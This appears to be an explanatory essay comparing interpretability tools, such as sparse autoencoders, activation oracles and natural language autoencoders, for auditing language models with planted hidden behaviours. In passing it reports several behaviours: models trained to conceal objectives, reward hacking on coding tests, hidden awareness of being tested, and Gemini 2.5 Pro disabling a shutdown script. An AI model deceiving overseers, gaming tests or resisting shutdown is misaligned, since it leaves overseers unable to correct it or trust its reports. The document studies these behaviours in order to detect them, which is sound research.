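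The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 settings it also had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times in each setting, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

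With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported about 37% in March 2026, but they then found an error in some of the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The three best tools, none of which used the model's internals, raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. For each tool, another language model wrote a large batch of varied prompts, and the agent read the responses. The best tool had the model continue plain text, outside the chat format.

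SAEs gave little benefit with any type of model. As a group, tools that use activations clearly helped only with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. With those models, the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse.

The SAE tool gave the agent a fixed report. The researchers ran 50 general questions through the model and recorded the 50 most active latents on each token. A language model then removed latents about syntax, along with any tokens whose latents had no common theme. The agent could not choose its own text and see which latents were active, although that was how the fastest team in 2025 had found its decisive latent. Goodfire had trained the SAEs on ordinary Llama, before anyone gave the model a hidden behaviour. The benchmark therefore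 tested only one way of using SAEs, which took little compute.

The report helped a great deal with one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent exposed this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and adding SAEs raised this to 8. The report listed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until it noticed that the model was biased against regulation of AI in particular. Even in this case, two of the prompt-writing tools did better than SAEs, succeeding in 15 runs each, as did activation oracles, one of the new competitors, which succeeded in 14.

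### Evidence that the agent could not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They told a language model the true behaviour, showed it one output from the tool, and asked whether that output revealed the behaviour or at least pointed to the right area. Some tools produced good evidence by this standard but did not help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

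Part of the gap arose because agents didn't use their tools. One tool let them have the model continue plain text, but when they had to write the prompts themselves, they never used it in two thirds of the runs. Other tools distracted the agents: steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

Agents using SAEs sometimes saw relevant evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test results. The report on this model included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and did not check for this kind of cheating.

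The gap only partly excuses SAEs. The language model that judged the evidence already had the answer, and a latent for programming contests looks like strong evidence to anyone who knows that the model cheats at programming, but like one topic in a long list to anyone else. Defenders of SAEs argue that a latent only has to give someone an idea to test, but the agent did not get the right idea from this latent, though it had every opportunity to test it.

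The length of the list makes the problem worse. If the 50 questions averaged 20 tokens each, the report would have had 50,000 entries before filtering. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a similar problem, saying that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them irrelevant to safety. It proposes training SAEs on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation, which gives one short list per turn. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active latents in an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active one in the SAE trained on averaged activations concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

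The agent's trouble with plain text supports the defenders in one respect, because it shows that a tool can look useless until someone finds the right way to use it. That tool was no better than chat until the researchers automated the prompts, and then it performed best of all. Sheshadri and colleagues had already put several rounds of work into filtering the SAE output, but they thought further work could improve their tools and more capable agents might narrow the gap. AuditBench is therefore weak evidence about what SAEs could do for a better auditor, but it gives no reason to expect them to beat the alternatives.

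### Turning activations into words

An activation oracle avoids the long list by letting the auditor ask a question. It is a copy of a language model with extra training in answering questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and put placeholder tokens in front of it. At an early layer, they add an activation vector $v$ from the model under study to the oracle's own activations $h$ on a placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

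$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracle then answers in words. It was trained on about a million questions with known answers. Some were about another model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some were about which words came just before or after the tokens that produced the activations. None of the activations came from models with secrets.

The oracles nevertheless worked on such models. One group of models hinted at a secret word but never said it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. Other models had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. The best earlier activation-based method for these models used SAEs, and the oracle beat that too. For one of the three kinds of secret, though, an unusual prompt worked better than the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues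 also took the results for the earlier methods from a previous study instead of rerunning them.

An auditor using an oracle still has to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. A natural language autoencoder resembles an SAE but has a few paragraphs of English in place of the list of latents. One language model, the verbaliser, reads an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average error:

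$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2,\qquad z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

Here AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor. The loss doesn't require the description to be readable, and in some early experiments it turned into garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this, the descriptions typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60 and 80%. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs had explained at least 65% on a different model, so neither method comes close to fully explaining the activations.

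The verbaliser's descriptions can combine ideas in ways that a fixed set of latents can't, and nobody has to work out what a latent means from the texts that activate it. But the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector, so covering a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million. An SAE can process every token with a small fraction of that compute.

### The 2025 model again

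The most direct comparison with SAEs uses the model from the 2025 audit. That model exploited what it believed were errors in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder on the same layer, using general text that excluded the documents about those errors. They then gave different combinations of tools to an auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model knew it was exploiting known errors in reward models.

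SAEs did not reliably improve the agent's success rate in any combination, but the natural language autoencoder did. Agents using it sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. Typically, such an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. SAE latents also exposed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea connecting them.

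The SAEs in the original auditing game were trained on the documents, and in Anthropic's later experiments with auditing agents, an SAE trained without them did not lead to a successful audit. This weakens the best-known success of SAEs, because an auditor of a real model may have no such documents to train on.

The comparison somewhat favoured the verbaliser. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents, while the SAE had to learn everything from activations on general text. But a company auditing its own model would have the same advantage. The choice of layer also mattered a lot, and an autoencoder trained at a later layer produced no mention of reward models. When the agents could search only the early training data, which contained the documents, search alone did well and the new tool added nothing.

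SAEs look better in the open replication of the 2025 model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents and then trained it to hide its objective. Two prompting tricks had revealed information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but they almost never worked on the replica. The researchers then used an SAE for ordinary Llama to examine the 20 latents that were most active on the token opening the assistant's turn. One of them was also active on the synthetic documents and wherever the replica exploited an error, whether by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote.

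An auditor who noticed this might have suspected that the habits had a common cause. But in ordinary Llama the latent is active mainly on chemistry terms and other technical text, so its usual description would not have revealed the cause. The researchers also had the list of errors when they recognised the pattern, and a real auditor would not. The two results are compatible if an SAE trained on general text can contain a latent that marks the right behaviour but whose description doesn't explain it.

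### Descriptions that invent things

A language model that describes activations can also make things up. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often gave wrong answers, and answered even when they had little information. A question can make this worse by suggesting what a plausible answer looks like. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their own oracles about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

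Natural language autoencoders are not asked questions that could prompt a particular answer, but they too make many false statements, and further training did not reduce the rate. Given a text about Korean historical records, one autoencoder generated the false statement that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. The false statements tend to be related to the text's subject. Statements about a text's general theme were more often true than statements about details, and statements that recurred on several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Removing a true statement from a description damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, though only on average.

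These rules of thumb come from statements that anyone can check against the text. The statements that matter in an audit are about what the model believes or intends, and nobody knows whether the same rules hold for them. Experiments can test some of these statements. One description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference. This produced the new rhyme only about half the time, which is still evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

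SAEs with poor labels can also mislead people, but anyone can check whether a latent was active and read other texts that activate it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE, being much simpler, is presumably less able to introduce information that isn't in the activations. They recommend using descriptions to find hypotheses, then checking those hypotheses with other methods.

Some newer rivals to SAEs are also simple. The October 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates* describes an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons in modern networks are readable without a second model.

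### Uses on released models

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than problems that arise by accident, so SAEs' contribution to work on released models also matters. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour in 2025, the model behaved perfectly, apparently because it could tell it was being tested. Researchers subtracted the activations on a prompt about talking to a real user from those on a prompt about being in a test, then steered the model away from the difference. This seemed to stop it from recognising the tests, so they could again measure how it behaved.

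In a talk published as *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) credited this success to the simple subtraction and said that attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless for it. Google DeepMind used the case as its motivating example for changing direction. But the researchers already knew which concept they wanted, so the case is not evidence against using SAEs to discover unknown concepts.

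Natural language autoencoders now also compete with sparse autoencoders as auditing tools. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they revealed signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noted that linear probes might detect the same thing.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) relied more on SAEs. Training GPT-4o to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. The OpenAI team compared SAE latents before and after such training and found several that represented misaligned personas. One, for a toxic persona, had the strongest influence on the malicious behaviour, and its activity helped predict which models would become misaligned. This is a good example of discovery, because insecure code does not obviously suggest a persona.

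Karvonen and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which examines the difference in a model's activations before and after training, without an SAE. Both this method and their oracle could generally identify what a model had been trained on, such as risky financial advice. This doesn't show that either would have found the toxic persona, because identifying the subject of the training data is easier than explaining why the bad behaviour spreads. Once someone has thought of a persona, they can easily compute a direction for it from contrasting prompts, as Sheshadri and colleagues did in *AuditBench* for personas such as "cartoonishly evil".

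Anthropic also used SAEs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release in 2026. For the system card, the company's safety report on the model, researchers used contrasting prompts to pick out groups of relevant latents, because reading all the active ones was unwieldy. They also used SAEs to check a finding from a natural language autoencoder. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers traced how latents affected the answer and confirmed that latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem and outweighed a latent for 92 on the tool's output.

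Defenders usually recommend SAEs for suggesting hypotheses that other methods then test. In this case the hypothesis came from the newer tool and the SAE helped to test it, and its simplicity was an advantage in testing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says demand for such investigations is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Over the past year, his team at Anthropic has moved from trying to decompose models completely to work that could help with safety within 18 months.

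## The basic-science defence

Probing, steering and auditing tests all measure how well SAEs help people do things. Some defenders reject that standard. They think the purpose of interpretability is to find out how language models work, and that a score on a detection or steering task is only a proxy for that. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves call probing a proxy. Researchers could therefore learn something true about a model from a tool that loses to a linear probe on every benchmark. It also wouldn't matter much that nobody has found a good use for the knowledge yet, because early science rarely has a known use. If this is right, the negative results are a weak reason to give up on SAEs.

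Few people dispute that benchmarks are proxies. It is harder to say whether SAEs have produced any understanding, and how anyone could recognise it without a benchmark.

The best evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. It used a cross-layer transcoder, not an SAE.

### Tracing a computation

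An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, while a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP processes the information at each token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the MLP neurons with sparse units. The units at layer $k$ read the activations there and help to predict the MLP's output at that layer and every later one:

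$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell}=\sum_{k\le \ell}W^{k\to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

Here $a^k$ lists how active the units at layer $k$ are, $W^{k\to\ell}$ holds the directions they contribute to layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted output. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues trained 30 million units across all layers.

For each prompt, they copied the attention patterns from the real model and added error terms for whatever the units did not predict. This let them calculate how much each unit contributed to the activity of every later one. The result was an attribution graph, which they pruned to its most important parts and simplified by grouping similar units by hand.

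The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers changed the units' directions in Haiku itself and checked whether the output changed as expected from the graph. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, the graph showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct path. When the researchers suppressed the Texas units and activated units for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

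### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

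Forcing up a unit for "rabbit" would probably make a model more likely to write "rabbit" eventually, so that alone would not show planning. Two other experiments are more convincing. In one, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and promoted "green" at one token position at a time. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. In the other, they suppressed the "rabbit" units, and in the middle of the line, where Haiku had written "like", it chose a different word that could lead to "habit". The planned ending had apparently been shaping the words before it.

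They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. But they found units for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these units or the model doesn't always plan.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a unit for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to units for answers ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95.

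The estimate only needs to be less than 5 away from the true sum, because the true sum is then the closest number with the right last digit. Here the closest is 95, which is 3 away from the estimate, while 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. An arithmetic test would have marked the answer correct without revealing that Haiku had used a different method. This mismatch matters to anyone who relies on a model's account of its own reasoning.

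The unit for 6 and 9 also provided an unusually good test of its label, because it was active in texts that contain no sums. One was an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, a year that a model can predict by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the unit with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from a label based on simple sums.

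### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose successful cases to publish, and they say even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One large gap is that the method takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model moves information from one token to another. The researchers offered a counterexample to their own method. When Haiku completed a French sentence about the opposite of "small", an important link between the units for opposites and those for "large" seemed to work by changing where the model attended.

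The interventions have limits as well. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to set the synonym units to six times their normal activity, a level the model would not ordinarily reach. Some of the checks also can't fail, because the researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects on units before that layer match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output, such as "Sacramento" or 1998.

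Outside researchers have repeated some of this work. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* confirmed that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure with little human guidance, but also found hints that different sparse models break down the same mechanism differently.

Google DeepMind lists the discovery of planning among the achievements of SAEs, adding in a footnote that the tool was technically a transcoder. Critics could object that none of this is evidence for SAEs, since an SAE, unlike a transcoder, doesn't predict one part of a computation from another. But the team believes the two have similar strengths and weaknesses. That seems fair. If the failures of SAEs count against transcoders, the successes of transcoders should count a little for SAEs.

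DeepMind also has its own example that did use an SAE. Its researchers found latents that indicate whether a model knows any facts about the person or thing a text mentions. Steering with these latents affected whether the model said it didn't know the answer. This connection was a real finding because the researchers had searched for the latents without reference to such replies, and it is easy to find some direction that interferes with them. The team valued the result mainly as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration, and less for what it taught them about why models make things up.

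### Telling insight from illusion

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind objected that researchers who only want to understand a model can easily fool themselves. The team had improved its own reconstruction scores, for example, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable. Readable latents are not a reliable sign of progress either, since SAEs trained on random networks have them too.

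Their remedy is the proxy task, an objective test that a researcher would expect to pass only after making real progress towards a larger goal. Probing on unfamiliar data was a proxy task because it tested a prediction the team had made in advance.

Basic science can meet Google DeepMind's demand for evidence, because DeepMind explicitly allows the task to be a prediction of the form "intervention X will have effect Y". The rhyming and addition experiments pass that test easily, even though there is no practical need for a better rhyming model. So a defender can accept DeepMind's demand and still reject the idea that SAEs must beat a linear probe.

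The remaining disagreement is about how long to explore without such a test. DeepMind recommends setting a limit in advance, and internally aims for signs of success within two weeks. When the time is up, it advises researchers to look for a task that their insights make possible, and to extend the deadline at most once if they can't find one. Jack Lindsey, who led the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, told DeepMind's team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not especially helpful along the way. DeepMind thinks his group has been unusually successful at exploration and that its record justifies looser rules, but doubts that this is true of most researchers.

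DeepMind also showed that understanding a model may not require looking inside it. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that the shutdown came first, it always complied. They were therefore able to determine whether the behaviour was misaligned without using an SAE. Even if the aim is understanding, SAEs still have to compete with easier methods.

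### Newton, Darwin and the case for patience

In a comment on DeepMind's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the team's habit of choosing projects by their expected impact. He thought that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that it is nearly impossible to predict how the greatest ones will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before developing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. In another online discussion, a commenter argued that if science had to beat baselines on practical tasks, Darwin would have earned no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops.

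The comparison is an effective reply to the demand for immediate usefulness, but a weaker one to the demand for tested predictions, because Newton's theory accounted in detail for the motions of the planets from the start. It also relies on two of the most successful scientists in history, while many other people have followed their curiosity for years and found nothing. Nobody could have told from the lack of applications which group SAE researchers belonged to.

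Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. Ngo clarified that he had mainly been criticising other areas of AI safety, which he considered less principled than pragmatic interpretability. He still preferred a scientific approach, partly because if it succeeded, people would know in advance that a model was safe. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven the development of AI, and so had helped to create the danger. The DeepMind team conceded that undirected science might produce the biggest breakthroughs and wanted some people to keep doing it, but thought that researchers already favoured it more than its value justified.

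Interpretability research has proved useful in unplanned ways before. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford mentions induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text. Their discovery led to better designs for a different type of model. He also mentions a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers, which its inventors used to build the best classifier of the time. These are good examples of early science becoming useful, but neither involved SAEs.

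Leo Gao of OpenAI made the fullest reply to DeepMind in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal mistaken assumptions all at once. He also argued that ambitious work has good tests. Researchers could write an explanation of when each unit is active, have a language model simulate the unit's activity from the explanation, and put the simulated values back into the network. If the explanations are complete, the network should perform as well as before. Gao said that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

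That gives ambitious research a way to measure progress, which answers part of DeepMind's objection. But it is an awkward defence of SAEs, because they are among the methods that score zero. Gao's main example of progress doesn't use them either. In a well-known 2022 study, researchers explained one simple behaviour with over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. Gao's team explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, by training new models in which most connections are zero. These models are small and built to be readable, and Gao could only guess that the approach would extend to existing models.

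A commenter doubted that full understanding was possible, since a model contains more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind. The commenter also couldn't see how Gao's programme differed from the pragmatic one if he would settle for good approximate answers.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post, makes the opposite complaint, that mixing the two programmes ruins both. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, and reviewers then compare their results with those of simpler methods that skip that work. Only projects that improve a metric survive, whether or not anyone learned anything from them. DeepMind's broad definition of a proxy task would prevent this if people applied it, but benchmark improvements are easier to compare than predictions about rhymes.

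*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise that keeps the sparse list of concepts but changes its purpose. One network reduces a model's activations to a short list of concepts, and a second network has to predict the model's behaviour from that list alone. The list is valuable because people can inspect it, whether or not it solves superposition. Better predictions would show that the list captures more of what drives the model's behaviour, which an SAE's reconstruction score does not show.

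### Basic science without SAEs

SAEs still contribute to basic research. Hoang and colleagues used them in 2026 to distinguish latents tied to facts from latents tied to operations, and the June edition of *Circuits Updates* proposed a version that describes whole turns of conversation. But several of the year's most ambitious studies relied on other tools, including the Jacobian lens and the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to find signs of a planned rhyme.

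The most direct challenge comes from researchers who have gone back to studying neurons. SAEs were developed because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, and Cammarata now argues that researchers misread the original evidence. In InceptionV1, an old image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he found that at least 99% were. He blames most of the earlier confusion on flaws in the architecture and weak tools, not on superposition.

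Results from an image model may not hold for language models, but Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in language models are also sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether these neurons are useful. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, and that direction can serve as a steering vector without any training. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

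That pattern resembles the record of SAEs, but using neurons requires no second network, leaves no reconstruction error and doesn't depend on a random seed. If these results hold up, the case for basic science will be as strong as ever, but the case for using SAEs to do it will be much weaker. The work is only weeks old, though, and Cammarata presents his explanation as a hypothesis. Cunningham and colleagues found in 2023 that SAE latents were easier to describe than neurons, so the new studies need a careful comparison with SAEs on the same models.

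### Anthropic's new balance

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from complete decomposition, the goal of SAEs and transcoders, and towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey announced in December 2026 that the team still does basic science, but now studies how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

Lindsey attributes the change largely to new demands on the team. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, and they may not be able to learn this from its answers.

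This partly supports the basic-science defence, because years of research without an obvious application left Anthropic with people and tools that it now needs. But the group with the best evidence for decomposing models no longer treats complete decomposition as its main goal. Lindsey's reasons concern urgency, so the decision doesn't show that the old programme would have failed. However, he expects safety work to need answers within months, so arguing that the research needs more time does little to defend it.
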